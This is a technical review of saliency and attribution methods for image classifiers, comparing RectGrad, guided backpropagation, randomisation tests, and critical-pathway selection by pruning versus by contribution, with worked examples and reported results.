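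| Rule for scoring a unit | Scores | Unit chosen | Its contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alone | 1, 10, −100, 1000 | $a_4$ | 0 |
| Activation alone | 3, 2, 1, 0 | $a_1$ | 3 |
| Absolute contribution | 3, 20, 100, 0 | $a_3$ | −100 |
| Signed contribution (RectGrad) | 3, 20, −100, 0 | $a_2$ | 20 |

The example is a good argument against selecting units by gradient or by activation. Selecting by gradient picks $a_4$, which is inactive, so setting it to zero changes nothing. Selecting by activation picks the unit with the smallest weight.

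The choice between absolute and signed contribution is less clear. Kim and colleagues concede that $a_3$ dominates the output, but they prefer $a_2$ because a classifier picks the class with the highest score, so the important units should be those that raise the score. This is a sensible way to find evidence in favour of a class, but it reproduces the output poorly. With $b = 0$ the full output is −77, much closer to the −100 from $a_3$ alone than to the 20 from $a_2$ alone.

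Selecting positive contributions can also produce wrong scores when a network has several layers. After the first selection, $R_i$ is no longer the true gradient, so $a_iR_i$ is no longer the unit's contribution. Suppose three units contribute 5, −5 and 1 to the output, as in the earlier cancellation example, and the first two both copy a lower unit $h$ whose activation is 5. Removing $h$ removes both copies and leaves the output at 1, so the true contribution of $h$ is zero. RectGrad blocks the negative copy and keeps the positive one, so a gradient of 1 reaches $h$ and gives it a score of 5, although it has no effect on the output. A rule based on absolute contribution would pass both copies, and their gradients would cancel correctly.

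Kim and colleagues tried absolute contribution in the lower layers of a real network, keeping the signed rule only at the top. They rejected it because the maps often highlighted the background or missed the distinctive parts of the object. They were judging readability rather than faithfulness, since the network might have been using the background.

### A patch with no information

To show that gradients can highlight irrelevant pixels, Kim and colleagues replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image, about a tenth of its area, with the same 10 × 10 patch of random pixels. Because the patch was identical in every image, it was useless for telling the classes apart. The network reached 73.1% accuracy on the altered data, compared with 74.6% on the originals. Its gradient maps were non-zero on the patch across the test images. RectGrad put little attribution there, and even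 less when combined with a smoother rule for pooling layers. DeepLIFT, which explains how the output differs from the output on a reference input, did about as well as plain RectGrad. The other methods all gave the patch noticeable attribution, even after a cut-off made their maps about as sparse as RectGrad's.

The patch carries no information about the label, but it doesn't follow that the network ignores it. Consider a linear class score with image pixels $x$, fixed patch $p$ and bias $b$:

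$$s = w \cdot x + v \cdot p + b .$$

Because $p$ never changes, the term $v \cdot p$ works as a second bias. Each training step that moves $b$ also moves $v$, in proportion to $p$. Nothing in the training data pushes $v$ back to zero, because a weight on a constant input does no harm. After training, the gradient of the score with respect to the patch is $v$, which is correct because a different patch $p'$ would change the score by $v \cdot (p' - p)$. A deep network is more complicated, but the same argument applies. Measuring the attribution inside the patch can't settle whether the output depends on it, but altering the patch in a test image and checking whether the output moves would test this directly.

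Kim and colleagues have better evidence from an experiment on the network's own activations. For 100 correctly classified images, they marked which positions belonged to the object. They then switched off object or background activations in random order at intermediate layers and recorded the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest. Switching off object activations reduced the gap more than switching off background ones. This supports giving the background lower scores, though not necessarily zero.

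The paper's explanation of the speckle is hard to reconcile with the claim that the speckle is false. If a network fails to filter out irrelevant features in the forward pass, those features reach the later layers and can affect the output. A backward pass that filters them out then describes a network with better filtering than the real one.

### Retraining on CIFAR-10

Kim and colleagues also ran two retraining tests: ROAR, which removes the top-ranked pixels, and KAR, which keeps them. They replaced pixels with a constant value at five levels from 10% to 90%, and trained three networks for each method and level. KAR is reported as the area above the accuracy curve, so lower is better in both columns.

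| Ranking | Top pixels removed (ROAR) | Top pixels kept (KAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.5504 | 0.4270 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5428 | 0.4185 |
| Gradient × input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5519 | 0.3928 |
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

RectGrad came first in both ROAR and KAR. Its lead in ROAR was only 0.0023 over gradient × input and 0.0177 over a random order, which could be due to chance with three networks per setting. Its lead in KAR was far larger.

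The difference between the two results may come partly from the shape of the selected region. RectGrad's top pixels tend to cover the object, so keeping them on a constant background leaves a silhouette, and Rong and colleagues found that a network can learn classes from such shapes alone. A shape that reveals the class would keep accuracy high in both tests, which improves a method's KAR score but worsens its ROAR score. That fits RectGrad's large lead in KAR and small lead in ROAR, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of shape from that of content.

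The baselines again had a cut-off that made them about as sparse as RectGrad, but they did not match its scores, so the sparsity of the finished map does not explain them. This was to be expected, since a cut-off at the end only creates ties, while RectGrad changes the ranking by removing units at every layer. Kim and colleagues found that background values in the plain gradient were fairly small in the higher layers and grew toward the input, so a threshold on the final map comes too late to remove them. They also report that RectGrad put less attribution on the background and produced less variation between neighbouring pixels. The first result concerns how well the map matches a human outline, and the second concerns how tidy it looks.

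### Guided backpropagation recovers the image

A sharp outline of an object can come from the image itself and have little to do with the network's decision. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation produces such outlines even from a network with random weights.

Their theorem concerns a small convolutional network with one layer of filters, a ReLU and a layer that adds up the results for each class. Write $y_j$ for the $j$-th small patch of the image, $w_i$ for the $i$-th filter and $V_{ijk}$ for the weight from that filter, at that patch, to class $k$. Up to scale, the guided backpropagation map for class $k$ is

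$$s_k(x) \propto \sum_j D_j^{\top} \sum_i \max(V_{ijk},0)\; w_i\; \mathbb{1}\!\left[w_i^{\top}y_j > 0\right],$$

where $D_j^{\top}$ puts each patch back in its place in the image. Suppose all the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. With many filters, the inner sum is close to the number of filters times

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(V,0)] \cdot \mathbb{E}\!\left[w\,\mathbb{1}[w^{\top}y_j>0]\right] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j\rVert}.$$

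The left-hand factor is the same for every class. The right-hand factor points along the patch $y_j$, because the filters that respond to a patch have a positive component along it, and their perpendicular components average out. Reassembling the patches therefore gives roughly the original image, whichever class the experimenter chose.

The input image appears in the explanation because the negative gradients are dropped. In the ordinary gradient, $\max(V_{ijk},0)$ becomes $V_{ijk}$, which averages to zero, so the contributions of different filters cancel and leave noise. Noise is the correct result for a random network, because its weights contain nothing learned. Small filters also help the image appear, because recovering a short vector takes fewer random samples. In the experiments of Nie and colleagues, a convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected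 one with 70,000 hidden units.

The argument for trained networks is only approximate. Trained filters respond to edges and ignore flat regions, so the method recovers a partial image made mostly of edges. To explain why the class still doesn't matter, Nie and colleagues cite two neurons in a late layer of VGG-16 that had very similar histograms of weights. They infer that every neuron in that layer sends back almost the same picture, and adding positive multiples of one picture gives the same picture. Similar histograms don't establish this, because two neurons can have identical histograms and still give their large weights to different inputs.

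Their experiments are more convincing. For each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures, they computed maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between the two maps. The distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation, in both random and trained networks. They also altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided map hardly changed.

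### The reply and the randomisation test

RectGrad includes guided backpropagation as a special case, so Kim and colleagues had to answer this result. They reply that the theorem doesn't apply to RectGrad because it selects units by the product of activation and gradient, which isn't normally distributed, and because its threshold varies from layer to layer. They also repeated the test with imperceptibly altered images. When the predicted class changed, RectGrad's maps usually changed strongly. When they did not, the maps of other methods also changed little.

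The reply is correct about the theorem, but a method that falls outside the theorem's assumptions can still have the fault the theorem describes. The altered images are also an imperfect test. Altering the input can change activations at every layer, and a hard threshold can select different units after a tiny change. The maps might therefore change even if they depend very little on the layers that decide the class.

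In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed a randomisation test. It replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputes the map after each step. Since the network's output changes, a map that explains the output should change too. Guided backpropagation failed their test. In *When Explanations Lie* (2020), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found a bug in the earlier code that had made the guided maps look identical even when the randomisation reached the early layers. With the bug fixed, the maps still didn't change when the last layer was randomised.

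Sixt and colleagues ran the test on many methods that modify the backward pass, including RectGrad with the recommended $q = 98$. They used 200 images and networks that included VGG-16 and ResNet-50. RectGrad and all the other modified methods except DeepLIFT gave maps that were insensitive to the weights of later layers. These methods also gave nearly the same map for the true class as for a randomly chosen one, with a structural similarity close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods.

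Sixt and colleagues proved why this happens for some of these methods. A backward pass that uses only positive contributions, rescaled at each layer, multiplies the incoming signal by a chain of matrices with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, the product of these matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every incoming vector into a multiple of the same vector. The last layers can then change the map's brightness but not its pattern. The proof doesn't cover RectGrad, because its threshold makes the backward pass non-linear. For RectGrad and guided backpropagation, Sixt and colleagues refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues, so the evidence for RectGrad's failure at $q = 98$ is experimental.

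This result undermines the most important part of the reply. The image-recovery theorem doesn't strictly apply to RectGrad, but Kim and colleagues wanted to show that its maps depend on the class, and a map that stays much the same when the later layers' weights are randomized can't show how the network chose between classes. A good score on a retraining test doesn't change this, because an object's pixels are informative regardless of how a method found them.

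It is unclear whether Sixt and colleagues tested RectGrad as published. They briefly describe it as zeroing the lowest percentiles of the gradient, but the actual rule uses activation times gradient. If their code followed that description, they tested the rule that picks the inactive unit $a_4$ in the example above. If the description is only shorthand, their finding applies to the published method. Repeating the test with the original code would settle the question.

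### How much of the noise is real

Removing speckle makes a map less faithful only if the network is sensitive to the scattered pixels. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the speckle reflects real sensitivity, caused by the sharp corner in the ReLU function.

They measure speckle by how much fine detail a map contains. A Fourier transform splits the map into coarse and fine patterns, and the expected frequency is the average over them,

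$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega\, S(\omega)\, d\omega ,$$

where $S(\omega)$ is the share of the map's power at spatial frequency $\omega$. A higher value means a grainier map. They then trained networks that differed only in how rounded the corner of the activation function was, with ten random starts for each setting on four datasets. The rounder the corner, the smoother the plain gradient maps. On pictures from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the expected frequency was 0.390 for the ReLU network and 0.202 for a rounded one, in the paper's scaled units.

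This is good evidence that some speckle comes from the network, because changing the network changed the speckle even though the map was computed the same way. It also means that a clean map can be faithful, since a smoother network has smoother gradients and its maps need no filtering.

The second half of the paper, on the price of smoothing a map after the fact, is weaker. Mehrpanah and colleagues define the loss of faithfulness as the difference between a method's expected frequency and that of the plain gradient:

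$$\Delta\mathrm{EF} = \left|\mathrm{EF}(\text{gradient}) - \mathrm{EF}(\text{method})\right| .$$

| Method | EF, ReLU network | ΔEF | EF, rounded network | ΔEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

By this definition the plain gradient is perfectly faithful, and any method that smooths the map loses exactly as much faithfulness as it adds smoothness, so the trade-off is built into the measure. The measure also doesn't account for where the detail lies, so a map with the right amount of detail in the wrong places would have a gap of zero. Guided backpropagation has a gap of 0.000 on the rounded network, but the gap doesn't measure whether its map depends on the class. On ResNet-50 its map was grainier than the gradient's,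 at 0.294 compared with 0.263, so dropping negative gradients doesn't always make a map smoother.

The plain gradient is also an imperfect standard, because it describes only the effect of small changes and can miss a saturated unit. Speckle can therefore accurately reflect the network's sensitivity and still be a poor guide to which parts of the image the decision depends on.

### Sharper and softer backward passes

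More recent work has tested related changes to the backward pass, though without RectGrad in the main comparisons. *Playing the Network Backward*, a study of how such methods route scores through a network, is the closest. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) works with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output score and divides it at each unit among that unit's inputs. In one version the share $p_i$ of an input with contribution $c_i$, computed separately for positive and negative contributions, is

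$$p_i \propto c_i^{\,1/T},$$

where $T$ is an adjustable temperature. At $T = 1$ the shares are proportional to the contributions. At $T = 0.5$ each contribution is squared, so two inputs that contribute 4 and 1 get 94% and 6% instead of 80% and 20%. Lower temperatures push the method towards keeping only the strongest units, without a hard cut-off.

On 565 ImageNet pictures and a vision transformer, the default setting placed 0.509 of the attribution inside the object's outline. The setting tuned for this measure, with a temperature of 0.4, placed 0.711 there, more than any rival method. But it did worse on a deletion test over the first 20% of pixels (7.48 compared with 6.97, where lower is better), and its maps were much less stable under small changes to the input (a sensitivity of 0.729 compared with 0.166). The tuned setting also differed in other ways, so temperature may not account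 for all of this. When only the temperature was lowered, which concentrates the attribution on the strongest routes, localisation improved steadily but output fidelity showed no steady trend.

The same study reran the randomisation test. After the whole transformer was randomised, the default map still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original, the highest of any method tested. But the routes the scores took back through the network had changed about as much as they differ between two fully random networks. Adding up many routes hides the differences between them, so a map can stay similar even when the calculation behind it changes. Someone who sees only the map still can't tell the trained network from a random one. The tuned, sharper settings kept slightly less of the original map, which counts a little in their favour.

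Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, instead let the gradient through more units. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies the gradient at a ReLU by 0 or 1, depending on the sign of the unit's input $z$. They leave the forward pass unchanged but multiply the gradient by $\Phi(z/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets how gradually the multiplier rises from 0 to 1. A unit whose input is just below zero therefore passes almost half of its gradient. They justify the new multiplier as an estimate of the average 0-or-1 multiplier over similar images, assuming that the units vary independently.

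An experiment on 1,000 ImageNet pictures compared four explanation methods with and without softened gradients. On two convolutional networks, softening improved the results in 33 of 40 comparisons. For the plain gradient on ResNet-50, the correlation between the attribution of removed patches and the resulting change in output rose from 0.241 to 0.389. For methods that already average over many noisy copies, the correlation fell, from 0.331 to 0.326 for SmoothGrad and from 0.344 to 0.306 for a related method that also adds noise to the weights.

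The softened map gives weight to inactive units, which contribute exactly zero to this output, so it describes a neighbourhood of images better than the single image being explained. Still, Satkiewicz and colleagues obtained cleaner maps and often better output fidelity by including weak units, so a noisy gradient map alone is not a reason to discard them.

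## Critical pathways chosen by pruning and by contribution

RectGrad discards units only on the backward pass and leaves the network that produced the output intact. Related methods discard units on the forward pass to find a small subnetwork, running from input to output, that still gives the same output for one image. Researchers call this subnetwork a critical pathway and take it to contain what mattered for that image. One way to choose the pathway is to search for any small set of units that reproduces the output, and another is to keep the units with the largest contributions. The two methods can choose different units even when both reproduce the output.

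### The pruning objective and guided routing

Let $a$ be the list of all activations on an input $x$, and let $m$ be a mask with a 1 for each unit that stays and a 0 for each unit set to zero. The pruning objective for that input is

$$\min_{m}\ \mathcal{L}\big(\Phi(x),\, \Phi(x;\, m \odot a)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert m \rVert_0 \le \kappa .$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the network's response, $\Phi(x; m \odot a)$ is its response with the mask applied, $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them, and $\kappa$ is the number of units allowed to stay. Lowering $\kappa$ until the masked response no longer matches the original gives the smallest sufficient set. The method therefore optimizes output fidelity under a size limit.

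Nobody can try every mask in a large network. Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, replaced the on-off mask with adjustable gates. Their method, distillation guided routing, multiplies each channel $k$ by a gate $\lambda_k \ge 0$ and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\, f(x;\lambda)\big) + \gamma \sum_k |\lambda_k| ,$$

where $f$ gives the class probabilities and $\gamma = 0.05$. The loss keeps the probabilities close to the original ones, and the penalty pushes gates towards zero. All gates start at 1, and the method takes 30 gradient steps on the same image, keeping every gate between 0 and 10. From the steps at which the top class is unchanged, it picks the gates with the lowest loss. If no step qualifies, it resets all the gates to 1.

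On the ImageNet validation images, guided routing kept an average of 13.5% of VGG-16's channels. Top-1 accuracy stayed at 70.79%, as the selection rule guarantees. Top-5 accuracy, which the rule doesn't protect, fell from 89.99% to 88.54%. Two simpler methods, which removed channels with small weights or small activations until the top class changed, still had about 89% of the channels left when they stopped. The comparison favours guided routing somewhat, because its gates can amplify a channel up to tenfold, while the other two methods could only remove channels. Wang and colleagues allow gates above 1 to compensate for changes elsewhere in the network, so the result is partly a retuned network, not just a selection from the original.

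They also tested whether the network depends on the critical channels by switching them off in the intact network. Removing the 1% of critical channels with the largest gates, about five of VGG-16's roughly 4,000 channels, lowered top-1 accuracy by 33.8%. Removing all the critical channels brought accuracy close to zero. The experiment compared channels with large gates to channels with small gates, not to randomly chosen ones, but it is decent evidence that the network depends on the channels with the largest gates.

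### A route the network never used

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, argue that the pruning objective has solutions that explain nothing. Removing an active unit changes the input to later units, and some inactive ones may become active. The pruned network can then produce the right response using units that were inactive in the full network.

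A network with three units is enough to show this. Let $a = b = 1$ and

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 2b), \qquad y = b + h .$$

| Units removed | $h$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| $h$ | 0 | 1 |
| $b$ | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ and $h$ | 0 | 0 |

In the full network, $b$ supplies the whole output and also holds $h$ at zero. Removing $b$ releases $h$, which supplies the same output by a route the network never used on this input. Suppose $a$ is an input that always stays and the search may keep one of the other two. Keeping $b$ and keeping $h$ both give a loss of zero, so the objective has no reason to prefer $b$. (If the search could also remove $a$, then $b$ alone would be the smallest solution, since $h$ needs $a$. A search that stops at any two units could still return $a$ and $h$.)

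Selection by contribution keeps $b$. At this input the ReLU is off, so $y$ changes one for one with $b$ and doesn't change with $a$. Activation times gradient gives 1 for $b$ and 0 for $a$ and $h$. A silent unit always scores zero because its activation is zero.

This success depends on the first-order estimate being wrong about ablation. Removing $b$ leaves $y$ at 1, so the exact effect of removing it is zero. The estimate leaves out the compensation from $h$ because the gradient is taken where $h$ is off. Khakzar and colleagues also score units with integrated gradients, which gives $b$ a score of 1 if $a$ and $b$ shrink to zero together, since $h$ then never switches on. If $b$ shrinks alone, $h$ switches on halfway and the score is 0. Their ranking across layers relies on the scores in a layer adding up to the effect of setting the whole layer to zero, which requires shrinking the units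 together.

Even the better explanation is incomplete. Someone told only that $b$ produced the output would expect $y$ to fall to 0 without it, but $y$ stays at 1 because the standby route takes over. Contribution identifies only the route that was active on this input. The same gap matters for circuits in language models, where *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for units whose effect grows after others are removed.

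### Reactivated neurons in VGG-16

To show that the failure can occur in a real network, Khakzar and colleagues built a greedy pruning algorithm that seeks it out. The algorithm starts with every neuron in place and repeats two steps:

1. Score each remaining neuron by its absolute contribution.
2. Remove the neurons with the lowest scores, but skip any whose score is exactly zero.

Ordinary pruning would remove inactive neurons early because their scores are zero. Skipping them keeps them in the network. When removing active neurons then activates some of them, they can produce the response in place of the removed neurons.

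Khakzar and colleagues extracted pathways from VGG-16 for 1,000 ImageNet images, keeping 10% of the neurons. About 69% of the neurons that greedy pruning kept had been inactive in the original network. For guided routing with all gates starting at 1, the share was about 8%. Pathways selected by contribution contained no inactive neurons, as the scoring rule ensures.

The algorithm was designed to produce such cases, so the 69% doesn't show how pruning usually behaves. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of all neurons is inactive on a typical image. If most are inactive, as Kim and colleagues suggested for ReLU networks, a random tenth of the network might contain a similar proportion. Khakzar and colleagues also don't report how closely the greedy pathways match the original response. Their argument depends on the pathways preserving that response, and although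 each removal should change the output only slightly, the errors can accumulate over many removals.

The 8% for guided routing is more informative because that method was a serious proposal. It suggests that the network was already using most of the neurons in the pathway. But a neuron that was already active can also change its role, and the count leaves out a neuron that fires at several times its original level. Wang and colleagues gate whole channels, while Khakzar and colleagues write the method with one gate per neuron. A channel can be active at some positions and silent at others, so the 8% may not carry over to the original method.

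The pathways depended heavily on the gates' starting values. When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the pathways drifted further from the originally active neurons. Starting the gates at 1 produced pathways that overlapped noticeably with those chosen by integrated gradients. Khakzar and colleagues offer this overlap as the reason Wang and colleagues found meaningful patterns. On a poster about the work, Khakzar and colleagues conclude that many paths satisfy the objective, because different pruning methods chose pathways that didn't overlap. This problem is more general than dead neurons. If several unrelated sets of neurons reproduce the response, reproducing it can't be the reason for calling one of them critical, and the choice depends on the search procedure.

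The gates can still be useful without identifying a mechanism. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on them to detect images altered to fool the network, with an area under the curve of about 0.9, where 0.5 is chance. Such a detector can work if gate patterns differ between normal and altered images, even if the channels with open gates aren't the ones that produced the network's answer.

### Images reconstructed from a pathway

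Khakzar and colleagues also tried to see what each pathway had encoded. They restricted the network to one pathway, froze its weights and adjusted an image by gradient steps to maximize the network's response. For a photograph of figs, the full network produced general features of the class "fig". A network restricted to all the originally active neurons produced something close to the original photograph. At 98% sparsity, the pathways chosen by contribution produced only the figs, while those chosen by pruning produced patterns resembling noise, except for guided routing with gates starting at 1.

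For a photograph of a bird, the highest-ranked neuron in the last convolutional layer of the contribution pathways responds to a bird's eye. The top neuron from guided routing starting from 1 is related to feathers, and the top neurons of the other pruning pathways have no visible connection with the photograph.

These pictures fit the argument, but they are a few examples judged by eye. The mask may also account for part of the result. The experiment with all active neurons suggests that the set of neurons active on a photograph contains enough information to redraw it. A mask chosen by contribution selects a subset of those neurons, so the figs could reappear partly because the mask itself contains information about where they were. A recognisable fig is therefore weaker evidence that a pathway contains the steps behind the decision than noise is that a pruned pathway no longer reflects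 the input.

### Holding the other neurons constant

Khakzar and colleagues rank neurons from all layers in a single list, by first-order contribution or by integrated gradients with 50 steps, and keep those above a cut-off as the pathway. They hold every other neuron at the value it had on the original image instead of setting it to zero. Their attribution map, which they call the pathway gradient, is the gradient of the resulting network with respect to the pixels.

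In the three-unit example, suppose the chosen pathway contains $h$ but not $b$. Setting $b$ to zero turns the network into $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a)$, whose gradient of 1 gives $a$ credit for an answer it did not produce. Holding $b$ at 1 gives

$$\hat{y} = 1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 2),$$

which has a gradient of zero at $a = 1$. The unit $h$ stays asleep because the signal that suppressed it is still there, and the map shows that this pathway had no influence. The same holds in a deep network: every neuron keeps its original input, so none can wake at the image being explained.

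Holding the other neurons at their original values also makes output fidelity meaningless, because any pathway, even an empty one, then reproduces the original output exactly on the original image. The procedure can show how a pathway responds to small changes in the image, but it can't test whether the pathway is sufficient.

The resulting network is also linear near the image. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and the piece changes when some neuron's input $z$ crosses zero. The distance from the image to the nearest change is

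$$\hat{\epsilon} = \min_i \frac{|z_i|}{\lVert \nabla_x z_i \rVert_2} ,$$

taken over the neurons whose input depends on the pixels. In the example, treating $a$ and $b$ as the input, $h$ has $z = -1$ and a gradient of $(1, -2)$, so it stays off for any change smaller than $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$. Khakzar and colleagues prove that a pathway chosen by contribution has a positive $\hat{\epsilon}$, because every neuron in it is active and so has $z > 0$. Within that distance the gradient is constant.

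This guarantee doesn't show that the pathway's gradient is more trustworthy than the full network's. A silent neuron with a negative $z$ doesn't break linearity either, so the full network is also linear in some region around any image at which no $z$ is exactly zero. A longer distance would make the pathway's gradient more trustworthy, but Khakzar and colleagues prove only that the distance is positive and don't measure it.

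In practice, the pathway gradient is a backward pass that blocks the gradient at every neuron outside the pathway, much as RectGrad does. The scores are better founded than RectGrad's because they come from the intact network, before any blocking. The first-order version also ignores their sign, so it keeps or drops equal and opposite copies of a signal together. But a cut-off can still keep a neuron that adds 5 and drop one that subtracts 4.9, and the map then shows an effect that the full network almost cancels.

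### Randomisation and retraining results

The pathway gradient passed the randomisation test on ResNet-50 because its maps for 1,000 ImageNet images changed as random weights replaced the learned ones. Guided backpropagation failed again. Khakzar and colleagues then ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs sorted by species, training three networks for each setting. They also removed the least relevant pixels first, without retraining, and measured how much the output changed. In all three columns, a lower area under the curve is better.

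| Map | ROAR, CIFAR-10 | ROAR, Birdsnap | Least relevant first, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.728 | 0.269 | 0.046 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.702 | 0.243 | 0.044 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.741 | 0.242 | 0.041 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.584 | 0.096 | 0.009 |
| Pathway gradient, first-order scores | 0.580 | 0.117 | 0.010 |
| Pathway gradient, integrated scores | 0.574 | 0.099 | 0.010 |
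| Pathway gradient, integrated scores, smoothed | 0.524 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

Applying integrated gradients to neurons and following the pathway back to the image did far better than applying integrated gradients to pixels. Khakzar and colleagues suggest this is because removing a single pixel of an object hardly matters, whereas a neuron stands for a group of related pixels, such as those of one object.

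The pathway gradient with integrated scores nearly tied with Grad-CAM, finishing ahead by 0.010 on CIFAR-10 and behind by 0.003 on Birdsnap. Smoothing its maps with morphological opening, an image filter that removes small isolated bright spots, improved its CIFAR-10 score by 0.050, five times its lead over Grad-CAM. Smoothing did not change which neurons were in the pathway. Since ROAR tends to give smooth maps better scores, the best score in the table depends on both the choice of neurons and the layout of the map.

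Khakzar and colleagues take the good maps as confirmation that contribution selects the right neurons. Scoring maps from pruned pathways would test this most directly, but they considered it senseless to make such maps and did not score any. They also did not score maps from an equally large random selection of active neurons. Without these comparisons, the improvement could come from blocking most of the backward pass at silent or weak neurons, regardless of which active neurons remain.

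### Contribution scores in later work

Later researchers have mostly chosen units by contribution, and their results support it over simpler rules. For *NPC*, a method for testing neural networks as engineers test software, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) built critical paths from the neurons in each layer with the highest relevance, as scored by layer-wise relevance propagation. Masking these neurons changed 98.9% of predictions on average. This shows that the paths are necessary, but Wang and colleagues' experiment showed the same for the channels with the largest gates, so the result doesn't favour contribution over pruning.

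Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) compared contributions with activations in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. They computed integrated-gradient contributions for the hidden channels of ResNet-50 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. At every layer they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were. They then grouped channels that tend to contribute together, chose the group most closely associated with each class, and removed either its top channels or everything else. Groups based on contributions identified necessary and sufficient channels more reliably than groups based on activations. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels sharply reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. The study supports the case against choosing units by activation,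 but it did not include guided routing.

Contribution and the pruning objective are also less opposed than the dispute suggests. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* used activation times gradient to solve a pruning objective in which the response to preserve was an internal feature of the network. It compared scores computed once in the intact network with scores recomputed during pruning, as the greedy algorithm does. Across several image networks, the two methods preserved the features about equally well. In one case, 13 of 12,864 convolution kernels (small grids of weights connecting one channel to another) gave activations that correlated highly with the original feature's over 2,000 images. The method either kept each kernel unchanged or removed it, so the result didn't rely on amplified gates. Repeated scoring therefore needn't lead to a bad pathway, and a small set chosen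 by contribution can also reproduce a response. Matching a feature over 2,000 images is a harder test than matching one output on one image, because a pathway is less likely to pass it by coincidence.

The most serious limit on contribution is that a neuron's effects can cancel out on the way to the output. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) scores whole routes from input to output. A route's contribution is the product of the local derivatives along it, added up as the input moves from a blank baseline to its actual value. The contributions of all routes add up exactly to the change in the output, and those passing through a neuron add up to that neuron's contribution.

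Liu and colleagues applied this to a small network trained on handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. One neuron in the lowest layer was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3", because strong positive and negative effects along its 16,384 onward routes nearly cancelled. The positive and negative totals were similar in size to those on other outputs, where the same neuron had a large net effect. A cut-off on neuron contribution would discard this neuron along with neurons whose routes are all weak. They picked it because its activation and contribution were poorly correlated, so the example doesn't show how common such neurons are.

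Liu and colleagues describe routes as the sparser description because the fraction of routes needed to reconstruct the neuron's effects was about 100 times smaller than the fraction of neurons needed. Counting routes reveals the cancellation, but a person still has to read roughly the same number of parts, because there are 128 times as many routes as neurons in one layer.

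## Pruning a network for one image before explaining it

Guided routing and the contribution methods treat the pruned network itself as the explanation. In *SPADE*, Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023) instead prune a copy of the network for a single image, then run an ordinary explanation method, such as a gradient map, on the pruned copy. They expect a clearer map because the copy lacks connections irrelevant to the image, and they argue that the map still holds for the full network.

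### Matching every layer

SPADE removes weights, the connections between units, and takes four steps:

1. Make thousands of altered copies of the image by cropping it and changing its colours.
2. Run these copies through the full network and record the inputs and outputs of every layer.
3. For each layer, find a sparse set of weights that best reproduces the recorded outputs from the recorded inputs.
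4. Put the sparse weights into a copy of the network and run the explanation method on it.

Let $W_i$ be the weights of layer $i$, $X_i$ its recorded inputs and $Y_i$ its recorded outputs. If the layer has $K_i$ weights and may keep a share $s_i$ of them, the third step solves

$$\min_{\tilde W_i}\ \lVert \tilde W_i X_i - Y_i \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \tilde W_i \rVert_0 \le s_i K_i .$$

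The remaining weights can take new values, so the pruning refits weights as well as selecting them. An accurate solver takes about 16 minutes per image. A rougher solver, which Soltani Moakhar and colleagues call FastSPADE, takes about 23 seconds per image, or about three when it processes many images together.

The altered copies matter because many sets of weights can match a single example. Suppose a unit computes $z = a - 2b$, and $a = b = 1$ on the image. A single weight of −1 gives the right answer, $z = -1$, whether it is on $a$ or on $b$. An altered copy has $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, so $z = -3$. When one weight has to fit both examples, the lowest total squared error is 0.2 with the weight on $b$ and 2 with it on $a$, so the fit keeps $b$.

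Matching every layer also prevents a problem that Khakzar and colleagues found, in which pruning activates a previously inactive unit and the network produces the right output through it. A search that matches only the final output allows this. SPADE would count it as an error, because the sparse weights have to reproduce each layer's recorded output, which is negative for the inactive unit.

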